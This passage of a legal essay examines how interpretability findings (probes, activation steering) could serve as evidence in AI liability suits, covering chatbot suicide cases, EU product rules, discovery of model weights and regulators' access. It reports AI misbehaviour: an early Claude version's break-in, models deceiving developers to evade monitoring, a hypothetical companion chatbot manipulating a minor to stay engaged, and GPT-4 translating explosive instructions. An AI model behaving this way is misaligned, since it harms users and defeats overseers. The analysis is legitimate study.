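Karvonen and Marks (2025) provide the clearest worked example in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, a study of models that screen job applicants. They gave the models real résumés from information technology workers, changed the names to signal a different race or gender, and compared how often each group got an interview. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate.

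In a simple test, the instruction worked, and the gaps between groups were about two percentage points or less. Karvonen and Marks then added realistic details, such as a company's name, its location and a description of its culture. With details from Meta's careers pages, the gap for Mistral Small 24B, an open model, rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

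To remove the bias, they altered the activations of four open models. For race, they averaged a model's activations on texts about each group and used the difference between the averages to find a direction *u* that tracked race. They also calculated *b*, the midpoint between the two groups along that direction. While the model read a résumé, they changed every activation *v* to

*v′ = v − (v·u − b)u*

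This moves each activation to the same neutral point along the race direction and leaves everything at right angles to that direction unchanged. They made the same correction for gender. The gaps fell below 1 point in most cases and below 2.5 in all, although the directions came from a separate set of artificial examples rather than the résumés.

Karvonen and Marks also measured the change's side effects. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, Mistral Small 24B dropped from 79.92 to 79.82 per cent, while Gemma-3 12B dropped from 73.19 to 69.48. In settings where the models had shown no bias, the share of candidates they accepted moved by at most 1.8 points. A court would need these figures to compare two designs. Mistral's developer would have little basis for objecting to a loss of a tenth of a point. Google, which makes Gemma, could argue that a loss of 3.7 points was too large,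 or that another method would do less damage.

The experiment is less important for proving that race affected a decision, because changing the name on a résumé is enough to prove that. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet reached a different decision on 63 résumés when only the demographic signal changed. Its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, so a claimant who relied on the chain of thought would have found no evidence of the effect.

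Altering the activations helps when nobody can change a candidate's apparent race without possibly changing something else. The models also favoured candidates who belonged to an alumni group at a historically Black college, such as Morehouse. Swapping Morehouse for Emory changes the candidate's apparent race, but it may also change the prestige of the college. Karvonen and Marks had built their correction for race from other examples, and it removed most of this bias too. They regard this as their strongest evidence that the models were responding to race. A defendant's expert could still object that the direction may carry other information correlated with race.

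A rejected applicant would normally sue under discrimination law, since product liability mainly covers physical injury and property damage. The study also covered only two racial groups and two genders, and its prompts generally lacked the detailed job descriptions that real employers use. But a claimant in a product case could copy its design by showing the harmful behaviour in realistic conditions, altering one representation, and measuring both the improvement in behaviour and the loss of performance.

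The results also support a simpler argument about breach, one that does not rely on activations. A company that tested its hiring model only on bare résumés would have concluded that the model was fair. A claimant could argue that a reasonable company would have tested it under realistic conditions.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The first major ruling on these theories in a chatbot case came from Florida. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old, spent months talking to Character.AI chatbots that played *Game of Thrones* characters, and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google, where the founders had built the language model LaMDA.

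In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of Garcia's claims proceed but dismissed her claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. The judge had to assume that her allegations were true, so she decided only that they would support a claim if Garcia proved them.

The defendants argued that Character.AI was a service, but the judge treated it as a product for claims that arose from defects in the app rather than from the ideas or expressions within it. Garcia had complained that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave its characters human mannerisms, had no way to report problems and did not let users exclude indecent content. The judge held, on the negligence claim, that the defendants owed a duty of care because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk they could control. The claim for failure to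 warn also survived. The judge was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

Garcia also accused Google of aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing. She alleged that internal Google reports had revealed LaMDA's dangers and that Character.AI was built on that model. The judge held that these allegations could support an inference that Google knew the product was defective. Reports about a model's activations could support a similar inference about its developer if a claimant obtained them.

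Garcia's case never reached a jury. Fortune (2026) reports that Google and Character.AI agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle her suit and those of other families, on undisclosed terms and with no admission of liability in the court filings. The court then dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or show good cause to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The law professor Eric Goldman had warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early victories like Garcia's might give claimants false hope.

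Internal evidence would have added little to the complaint about missing age checks, which anyone could see. It might have strengthened the complaint about how the characters behaved. If researchers had found that the model represented Setzer as a child in distress while it continued the romance, Garcia could have argued that the app already had the information it needed to break off, and that a safer design would have used a probe to trigger a warning or a message from outside the story. A developer would struggle to call that design impractical if the probe worked on its own model.

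A finding about what a character "meant" by its words could also have hurt Garcia's case. The judge's ruling separated the app's design from the ideas it expressed, and such a finding would have drawn attention to those ideas. Garcia would have done better to present it as evidence that a safeguard was missing.

### *Raine v. OpenAI* and the California cases

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 for strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that they allege OpenAI used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. If true, this is a strong argument that a feasible alternative design existed, because OpenAI would already have had the safeguard.

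OpenAI's answer mainly disputes that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company argued that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he had experienced suicidal thoughts for years before using it. Even if steering proved exactly why ChatGPT replied as it did, the jury would still have to decide whether different replies would have saved him.

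In February 2026, the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) brought *Raine* together with other suits against OpenAI. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that the order covered twelve cases and paused them until a trial judge was assigned. The motion behind the order, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), discussed eight of the cases. Five of those involved deaths, and four relied on negligence per se, the doctrine that breaking a safety law can itself be a breach of duty. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the claimants allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts.

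As of early December 2026, no court was known to have decided in *Raine* whether ChatGPT was defective or OpenAI was negligent. Later rulings have mostly concerned procedure. In *Lyons v. OpenAI*, for example, a federal judge refused in April to pause a suit for a related state case (Daily Journal, 2026). The suit blames ChatGPT's design for the suicide of a man who had killed his mother. New claims continue to arrive, including three announced in October by Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the claimants.

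*Gilead Tenofovir Cases* (August 2026), a drug case, may affect what these claimants have to prove. Patients who took an HIV medicine made by Gilead accepted that it was not defective, but alleged that the company had delayed a safer drug to protect its profits. Justice Groban wrote for the California Supreme Court that a defect is an essential element of any product liability claim, including one based on negligence. The court refused to impose a duty to bring the safer drug to market. It left open whether a drug maker could ever be liable for harm from a drug that was not defective.

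If courts apply the same reasoning to AI, a claimant would have to show that the model on sale was defective, not just that the developer had a safer one in its laboratory. An alteration like Karvonen and Marks's fits that requirement better than a new model would, because a developer can apply it to the existing model without years of trials. The developer might reply that an early interpretability result is no more reliable than Gilead's first human trial of the safer drug, which lasted 14 days and had 30 subjects. That reply is persuasive if researchers have tried the alteration only on artificial examples, but much less so if they have already measured its effects in realistic use.

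### A malfunction doctrine for AI

Claimants may not always need to identify the fault. Under the malfunction doctrine in product liability law, jurors can infer a defect from the accident itself if such accidents do not ordinarily happen without one. If a new television bursts into flames, the owner does not have to find the faulty part. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* proposes adding a similar doctrine to negligence law. It would apply when a model behaves in a way that closely resembles an intentional tort or a crime, or clearly falls short of legitimate expectations of safety. The claimant could then take the case to a jury without further evidence of breach.

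As of early December 2026, no court was known to have adopted the proposal. If one did, a claimant could rely on the conduct alone in a case like the Hugging Face intrusion. The developer would have more reason to offer interpretability findings, to persuade the jury that it had tested the model carefully and found no sign of the danger. Claimants might still want these findings in borderline cases. For example, a chatbot that quotes a false price may simply be wrong, but its behaviour looks much more like fraud if its activations represented the true price at the time.

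Under the proposal, a developer that took every sensible precaution could still face a jury whenever its model did something terrible, and jurors might treat the event as proof of carelessness. That would bring negligence close to strict liability, although Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because it takes more account of AI's benefits to people other than its makers and users.

Ramakrishnan concludes that regulators or neutral experts must check developers' work in advance, because liability also gives developers a reason not to look for risks. A malfunction doctrine might weaken this incentive a little, since a developer gains less by avoiding findings if the claimant can reach a jury without them.

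### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive takes a similar approach. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive continues to govern older products, but a substantial update after that date can bring an existing model under the new rules. Liability does not depend on fault. Only individuals can claim, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not use the directive. Claims are limited to certain losses, such as death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data.

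A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, or than EU or national law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including how people could reasonably be expected to use the product and whether it can keep learning after release. A better product or a later improvement does not by itself prove a defect. A claimant who showed that steering makes a model safer would still have to show that the original model fell below the required standard of safety.

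The claimant must normally prove the defect, the damage and the connection between them, but the Directive makes courts presume a defect in three situations:

- the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence when a court requires it
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred
- an obvious malfunction causes the damage during reasonably foreseeable use

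Courts must also presume causation if the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect.

A further presumption could matter most for AI. The court must presume a defect or causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The Directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, add that a claimant suing over an AI system need not explain how the system works to establish this difficulty. The defendant can rebut any of the presumptions.

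A claimant could use an interpretability finding to show that a defect was likely, even if the finding was too uncertain to prove one. The developer could use its own findings to rebut this, or argue that its explanation of the model had made it manageable for the claimant to prove a defect. That argument would be weak if the claimant needed a team of researchers to check the explanation.

Developers can also escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may exclude this defence. Under the 1985 directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that the standard was the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not usual industry practice. If courts read the new Directive in the same way, each published interpretability method will narrow the defence, even if few developers use the method. For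 example, once researchers publish a reliable way to detect that a chatbot represents a user as suicidal and encourages them anyway, its developer will struggle to prove that nobody could have discovered the fault.

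## Obtaining and preserving the finding

Nearly all of this evidence is on the developer's computers. Someone harmed by a chatbot may have a copy of the conversation, but computing the activations behind it requires the model's weights, the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds. Developers of the most capable models rarely release the weights, so an outsider needs a court order, a regulator's help or the developer's consent.

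### Discovery of existing research

In an American civil case, each side can demand documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery. The federal rules allow requests for any unprivileged material that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case. A claimant could ask for interpretability reports on the model that caused the harm, the data behind them and staff messages about them. The claimant could then question the researchers under oath.

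Such requests can extend to personal writing. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March, in the copyright litigation that The New York Times and others brought against OpenAI, magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered the company to hand over portions of its president's journal. An executive's private note about a researcher's warning might also be discoverable, and could be better proof of what the executive knew than the research report. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, expect company lawyers to respond by pressing for less candour, which would add to companies' incentive not to investigate their models' goals.

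Judges also refuse requests for material unrelated to the dispute. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Denied Request to Obtain New York Times' AI Tool Logs* (2025) reports that Wang denied OpenAI the logs of an AI tool the Times used because they were neither relevant nor proportional. A claimant suing over a companion chatbot would similarly struggle to obtain research on whether a coding agent cheats in tests. A request is more likely to succeed if it names a model version and a kind of behaviour.

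### New tests on the weights

Often nobody will have studied the behaviour before it caused harm, so the claimant will need a new test. Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a party "inspect, copy, test, or sample" an opponent's electronic information. That wording seems broad enough to cover model weights, but as of early December 2026 no court was known to have ordered a developer to let an opponent run interpretability tests on them.

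A developer would object that its weights are among its most valuable secrets and that it could not recall a leaked copy. Courts usually handle such objections with a protective order, which limits who may see the material and what they may do with it. In software patent cases, the order commonly requires the source code to be kept on a computer with no internet connection, where named experts can read it but print only a few pages.

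Weights are harder to handle this way. A large model runs on a cluster of specialised chips, so the claimant's expert would probably have to work on the developer's own machines. The expert would also have to choose each experiment based on the results of the last, and the developer could see how the claimant's case was developing unless the order gave the expert a private workspace.

The developer might offer to run the tests itself and hand over the results. OpenAI made a similar offer in the copyright litigation when the plaintiffs wanted 20 million ChatGPT conversations, proposing to search them and produce only those that involved the plaintiffs' work. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that she found the company had not explained how this put users' privacy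 at risk, given the protective order. District Judge Sidney Stein rejected OpenAI's objection (OpenAI, 2025), according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, noting that Wang had weighed the limit on the number of logs, the removal of identifying details and the protective order.

A claimant could argue from this ruling that a defendant should not control the search. The argument is stronger for a probe than for a text search, because the choice of training examples, layer and threshold can change the probe's result. But OpenAI could remove users' identities from the logs and the logs would still be useful to the plaintiffs. No similar edit would make a model's weights safe to hand over while keeping them fit for testing.

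A judge might prefer a neutral expert who follows a protocol that both sides have seen. The protocol would fix the model version, the conversations, the concepts to look for and the results that would count for or against each side. Without those limits, an expert could search thousands of features until one looked damning.

The expert's own files need protection too. In November 2024, OpenAI engineers erased work that the Times's experts had stored on a machine the company provided for searching its training data. OpenAI blamed a configuration change that the plaintiffs had requested. An expert who tests a model on the developer's hardware should keep a copy of the results elsewhere.

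### Tests run at a lawyer's direction

A developer that expects a lawsuit may ask its lawyers to commission the tests. American law protects confidential communications between lawyer and client made to seek or give legal advice. It also protects "work product," meaning material that a party or its representatives prepare because they expect litigation. Sending an existing report to a lawyer does not make it privileged, and under *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), employees can still be made to reveal the facts they know, even after telling them to a lawyer.

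The *Capital One* data breach litigation (2020) suggests when a court might order a company to hand over a report its lawyers commissioned. After a hacker stole customers' data, the bank's lawyers had the security firm Mandiant investigate. A federal magistrate judge in Virginia ordered the bank to produce Mandiant's report because Mandiant already had a contract for the same kind of work and would have written much the same report without a lawsuit. The bank had also shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant.

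By that reasoning, an NLA audit that a developer runs before every release is ordinary business, even if a lawyer commissions it. The developer has a much stronger claim to protection for a special test that counsel orders after an accident and whose results only the legal team sees.

Even then, a claimant can obtain the factual parts of work product by showing a substantial need for them and no reasonable way to get the equivalent. The claimant has an equivalent if the model still exists and the court allows a new test. But if the developer has deleted the model, its lawyers' test may be the only one ever run, and the case for disclosure is strong. A company also generally cannot use a favourable privileged test at trial while withholding unfavourable ones on the same subject.

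### Article 9 of the Product Liability Directive

Many European countries have no general system of discovery, so the disclosure rule in Article 9 of the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), could matter more there than an equivalent rule would in the United States. Once a claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal," as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, and can require the defendant to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand, which would rule out a page of raw activations.

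When a defendant withholds evidence, the presumption of a defect helps a claimant who suspects that a damaging report exists but cannot prove what it contains.

It is less clear whether Article 9 covers new tests. A recital of the Directive extends disclosure to documents that the defendant has to create by compiling or classifying available evidence. A developer could argue that running a probe on an old conversation goes beyond this because it produces a new measurement. The claimant could reply that the weights and the conversation are at the defendant's disposal. National courts will have to settle the point. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for putting the Directive into national law, and after a correction published in May, the Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026.

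### What regulators can see

Regulators can request information without filing a lawsuit, but most of the new AI laws entitle them to summaries and incident reports, not to research data.

| Law | What the developer must provide | Does it reach interpretability results? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework, summaries of risk assessments, and incident reports within 15 days | Only in summary, and only if the developer's risk assessment used them |
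| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A published safety framework, and incident reports within 72 hours | Not directly |
| Illinois's SB 315, with audits from 2028 | An annual independent audit | Possibly, if the auditor needs them to check the developer's claims |
| The EU AI Act | Technical documentation, serious incident reports, and further information or access to the model on request | Yes, if the AI Office asks for them |

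*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Reportable incidents include a model using "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. An interpretability finding could help a developer decide whether the model was deceiving it or had made a mistake. But if the model has not acted this way, a finding that it is inclined to deceive is not an incident under that definition.

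SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. If a developer told the public that it had seen no sign of a dangerous goal when its researchers had found one, their finding would be evidence of a violation. The incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so a claimant would have to seek the developer's copy through discovery.

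The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes a similar law, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The version New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would also have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate them. Lawmakers later rewrote it largely on California's model.

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of large developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. How much an auditor sees may depend on what the developer promised in its framework. If the framework relies on probes to rule out deception, the auditor can hardly verify compliance without looking at the probes' results. An auditor has less reason to ask for interpretability results if the framework never mentions them.

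The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has the strongest powers. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can request the developer's documentation, which for the riskiest models includes evaluation results, and any further information it needs to assess compliance. Under Article 92, the Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so if the documents are insufficient or it is investigating a systemic risk. It can request access through "further appropriate technical means," including source code, which seems broad enough to include activations. The Commission has been able to enforce these powers with fines since August 2026. But confidentiality rules bind the Office, so its findings would not automatically reach a private claimant.

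### METR's redacted assessment

Developers also give some outsiders access voluntarily. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. Anthropic explained that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, so it lets evaluators see the evidence and publish their reasoned conclusions.

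METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed in November. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that over about 11 weeks METR interviewed staff and analysed internal data that Anthropic provided. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the confidential details it removed could help rival developers move faster.

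The assessment concerned the speed of research, not any model's goals. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the assessment's list of data, which includes training metrics, benchmark scores and interviews but no interpretability results. A claimant would still face the same obstacle with a redacted review of an interpretability finding, because an opposing expert cannot test a conclusion without the data behind it.

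Public summaries can also leave out doubts that matter. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at "not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold already. If the public version of an interpretability report similarly left out the researchers' doubts, it could mislead either side in a lawsuit about the strength of the findings.

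A reviewer may not have seen everything even when nothing was redacted. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication but removed nothing from it. However, the reviewers had worked only from the company's internal report. Earlier in the year, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all gave access to raw chains of thought. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted.

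METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A claimant's lawyer could use such a table as a list of documents to request. Redacting a publication does not protect the material from a subpoena, although a judge may restrict who sees it. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the assessment at all, but wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full version.

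### What to keep so that others can repeat the finding

An activation depends on the model's weights and on the text it has processed so far. If *θ* stands for the weights and *x₁, …, xₜ* for the pieces of text up to a given point, the activation there is

*hₜ = f(θ; x₁, …, xₜ)*

Researchers who have the model's weights and the recorded text can recompute the activation years later, with only small rounding differences between chips. They can feed the recorded words to the model, so it does not have to generate the same words again.

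Saving the model's weights and the text usually takes less storage than saving the activations. Suppose a model has 100 layers and the activation at each layer contains 8,000 numbers of two bytes each. The activations for one token (a short piece of text) take up 1.6 megabytes, so a long agent session of 100,000 tokens would need 160 gigabytes, while the text itself would fit in less than one megabyte. A trillion two-byte weights take up two terabytes, but the developer has to save them only once to re-examine every session the model ran.

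To let somebody else repeat a finding, the developer should keep:

- the exact checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the weights at one moment, and the software that ran it
- the prompts, including the system prompt and any documents added to the conversation
- the full transcript, including tool results and any chain of thought hidden from the user
- the sampling settings, which control how randomly the model picks its words
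- the probe's weights and training data, or the sparse autoencoder or NLA itself
- the analysis code, with the layer and threshold the researchers chose and the analyses they discarded

Sampling settings matter more for measuring how often the model repeats the behaviour than for recomputing an old activation. A user's copy of the conversation may be too incomplete for either purpose, because it normally omits the system prompt and hidden reasoning.

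If a sparse autoencoder is lost, training a new one may not recover the feature on which the original finding relied. Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) note in *Interpretability as Alignment* that sparse autoencoders do not reliably learn the same features from one training run to the next. They propose that models produce tamper-proof logs linking each decision to the internal circuits behind it. Such logs would help a court, but Sengupta et al. concede that methods for tracing circuits do not yet scale to the most advanced models. In the meantime, researchers can save the items above.

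Updating a model causes a subtler problem than deleting it. Further training changes *θ*, so the same conversation produces different activations, and a probe fitted to the old activations may give misleading readings on the new ones. If the probe finds nothing in the updated model, the goal may be gone or the probe may have stopped working. Either way, the result is weak evidence about the model that caused the harm. In the copyright litigation, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million outputs from before the company introduced a filter against reproducing protected text. A claimant in an AI injury case would want the model from before the fix for the same reason.

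The model version at issue may never have been released. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed it, and staff found the relevant transcripts only in August, while assembling material for METR. They then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. Anthropic could run these searches because it had kept the transcripts, but recomputing the activations from January would also require the weights of that early version. In 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models and those in significant internal use, but this commitment might not cover every checkpoint from training.

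Businesses that rent a model have even less control. A general product name can point to a new checkpoint from one month to the next, so a deployer should record the exact version that produced each reply and ask the developer to preserve that version as soon as something goes wrong.

American law requires a party to preserve relevant evidence once it reasonably anticipates litigation. Law360 reports that in June 2025 Stein upheld OpenAI's obligation to keep preserving ChatGPT logs despite the company's concerns about users' privacy. SB 53's retention rule is much narrower. It requires developers to keep for five years whatever they redact from documents the Act makes them publish, but it does not mention checkpoints or probes.

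If a developer deletes a checkpoint it had a duty to keep, having failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it, and nothing can replace what was lost, Rule 37(e) lets the judge order measures to cure the harm to the other side. The judge can tell jurors to presume that the lost material was unfavourable only after finding that the developer meant to deprive its opponent of it. A developer that retired the model on its normal schedule, before anybody complained, would probably face no penalty, and the claimant would have to rely on whatever readings the developer's researchers had already taken.

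## Reading what a finding says about a goal

A party describing a finding to a judge can easily claim more than the experiment showed. It might restate "the probe fired" as "the chatbot knew," and then as "the chatbot wanted." Each restatement adds a claim that needs its own evidence.

### From decoding to goals

The possible claims form a ladder, with the most modest at the bottom. In the table, *X* is whatever the finding concerns.

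| Claim | Evidence needed | Usual overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| **Decoded:** information about *X* is present in the activations | A probe or other tool recovers *X* from examples it has not seen before | "The model knew *X*" |
| **Used:** the model's representation of *X* affects what it does | Changing that representation changes the behaviour, and an equally large random change does not | "The model did it because it believed *X*" |
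| **Treated as true:** the model acts as though *X* is the case | The effects make sense given *X* in many contexts, and disappear when the model gets good evidence against *X* | "The model knew *X*, so the company did" |
| **Pursued as a goal:** the model acts to bring *X* about | The model finds another route to *X* when researchers block the first, and does so in varied situations | "The company wanted *X*" |

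Decoding information from a model's activations falls well short of showing that the model uses it. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, navigate to a goal square in a text maze. Their best probe reconstructed a rough map of the maze from the model's activations, with about 70 per cent of the squares right. Even in the largest mazes, it placed the goal within two steps of its true position on average.

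The researchers then tried to change the model's moves by inserting activations from a maze with the goal or the agent somewhere else. Changing one layer at the points where the probes had read the map had no effect. The moves changed only when the researchers altered every layer at once, either at the maze text or just before the answer. An expert could therefore testify that the goal's position was readable at a given layer, but not that the model used what the probe had read there to choose its moves. The failed single-layer intervention does not prove that the model didn't use that information, since it may carry the same information in several places.

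Researchers have overstated the evidence about models' beliefs before. Williams and colleagues describe how Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to tell true statements from false ones and titled their paper "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying." The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann found that these probes often relied on features that were only correlated with truth in the training examples. They also argued that a state is not a belief unless the system uses it. Marks and Tegmark answered part of this criticism by altering activations along the direction their probes had found, which made models treat false statements as true and true ones as false. Herrmann and Levinstein have since suggested that a representation can be more or less belief-like. That view is reasonable, but it is hard for a court to apply because the court must find that somebody either knew a fact or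 did not.

Williams and colleagues point out that believing a house is on fire is different from intending to set it on fire. A feature labelled "house fire" might be active in either case. Most labels name only a topic, so a court cannot tell from them whether the model expected something, feared it or was trying to bring it about.

### A probe for "the user is a minor"

Suppose a 14-year-old girl spends weeks in a romantic role play with a companion chatbot, and her parents sue the developer. Their expert gets access to the model and trains a probe on conversations with users whose ages are known. The probe flags the girl as a minor from the third day of her conversation, after she mentions a maths test and complains that her mother has taken her phone.

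The expert should first test the probe on messages from teachers and from adults who write stories about teenagers, to check that it is not just detecting talk about school. If the probe passes, the parents' lawyer can say, "From the third day, the model's activations contained information indicating that the user was probably under 18." This is only a claim about what can be decoded from the activations, but it may be enough to argue, as Garcia might have done, that the design lacked a safeguard. That argument does not depend on whether the chatbot used the information.

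To find out whether the chatbot used its representation of the user as a minor, the expert replays the conversation many times with that representation suppressed. Suppose the share of romantic replies falls from 45 to 20 per cent, while suppressing a random direction makes no difference. The lawyer can then say that representing the user as a minor made romantic replies more likely, which is very damaging to the developer. If the share instead rises from 45 to 70 per cent, the representation made romantic replies less likely, and the developer could argue that its safety training had partly worked, even though the probe's reading of the girl's conversation would be the same.

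The expert can next test whether the model treated the user's age as a fact. In copies of the conversation, the expert asks the chatbot to recommend a film, help buy wine and guess when the user will leave school. If its answers suit a 14-year-old every time, but change once the user convincingly explains that she is a teacher quoting her pupils, the lawyer can say that the model responded throughout as though the user was a minor. People would ordinarily call that knowing, but it would not show that anyone at the company knew, because employees may never have read the conversation.

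A chatbot cannot make its user a minor, so a claim about a goal needs a different *X*, such as "keep this child talking." Suppose the chatbot flatters the girl whenever she tries to leave. The expert stops it from using flattery and watches whether it turns to guilt or cliffhangers. The expert also tells it that the user will stay for another hour whatever it writes, to see whether it stops trying to keep her. The expert then repeats everything with adult users to check whether the chatbot treats everyone this way. If the results support the claim, the lawyer can say that in these tests the model worked to keep minors in conversation and changed tactics when one was blocked. The tests don't show whether anyone at the company wanted that.

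### What the model "optimised for"

A complaint might allege that the chatbot "optimised for engagement." That phrase can mean three things, and a different person may be responsible for each. The *training objective* is the score that the developer's training process pushed upwards. The *learned goal* is what the finished model tends to pursue, and it may be something nobody chose. The *prompted goal* is an instruction that a deployer or user gives the model in a prompt.

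An agent can learn a goal that differs from its training objective. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) discusses an agent trained to collect a coin in the video game CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. An agent trained with coins in varied places did go after the coin. Anyone who inferred the first agent's goal from its reward alone would have been wrong.

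Prompted goals are easier to recognise. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana." When asked about breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting once the user mentioned a banana, but continued when the user mentioned an apple.

A model's behaviour may also reflect both a prompted goal and habits from training. When Arghal and colleagues put a key that opened nothing in the maze, the agent picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its wasted moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect that the agent had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the instruction to reach the goal.

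For the companion chatbot, each meaning requires different evidence. If the developer rewarded long conversations, its training records will prove it without anyone examining activations. If the developer rewarded only good ratings from users, and the model learned by itself to discourage goodbyes, the parents need tests on the model. Those tests would support a claim about a defect or about what the company should have known, but would be weak evidence of the company's purpose. If the app's operator wrote "keep the user talking" in the system prompt, the operator becomes the focus. The expert can remove that prompt and run the conversation again. If the model still discourages goodbyes, the prompt does not fully explain the behavior.

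### Formal tests of intention

The idea of guaranteeing an outcome and watching what changes comes from Ward and colleagues' proposed definition of intention. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome by an action if some other action would be just as good for the agent if it were also guaranteed to cause that outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would not light the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still light it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. So he intends to get the money but not to destroy the car.

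This test matches direct intent but leaves out oblique intent, so an AI agent that "did not intend" some damage under it may still have predicted that damage with near certainty.

Ward and colleagues also give a version that relies on behaviour alone. Researchers guarantee the outcome in the agent's environment, and if the agent then acts differently, it counts as having intended that outcome. They prove that the two versions agree only for an ideal agent, which always chooses the best policy and changes course only when it gains by doing so. Language models are not ideal agents, so the behavioural test can give misleading results. In one of the trials, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives.

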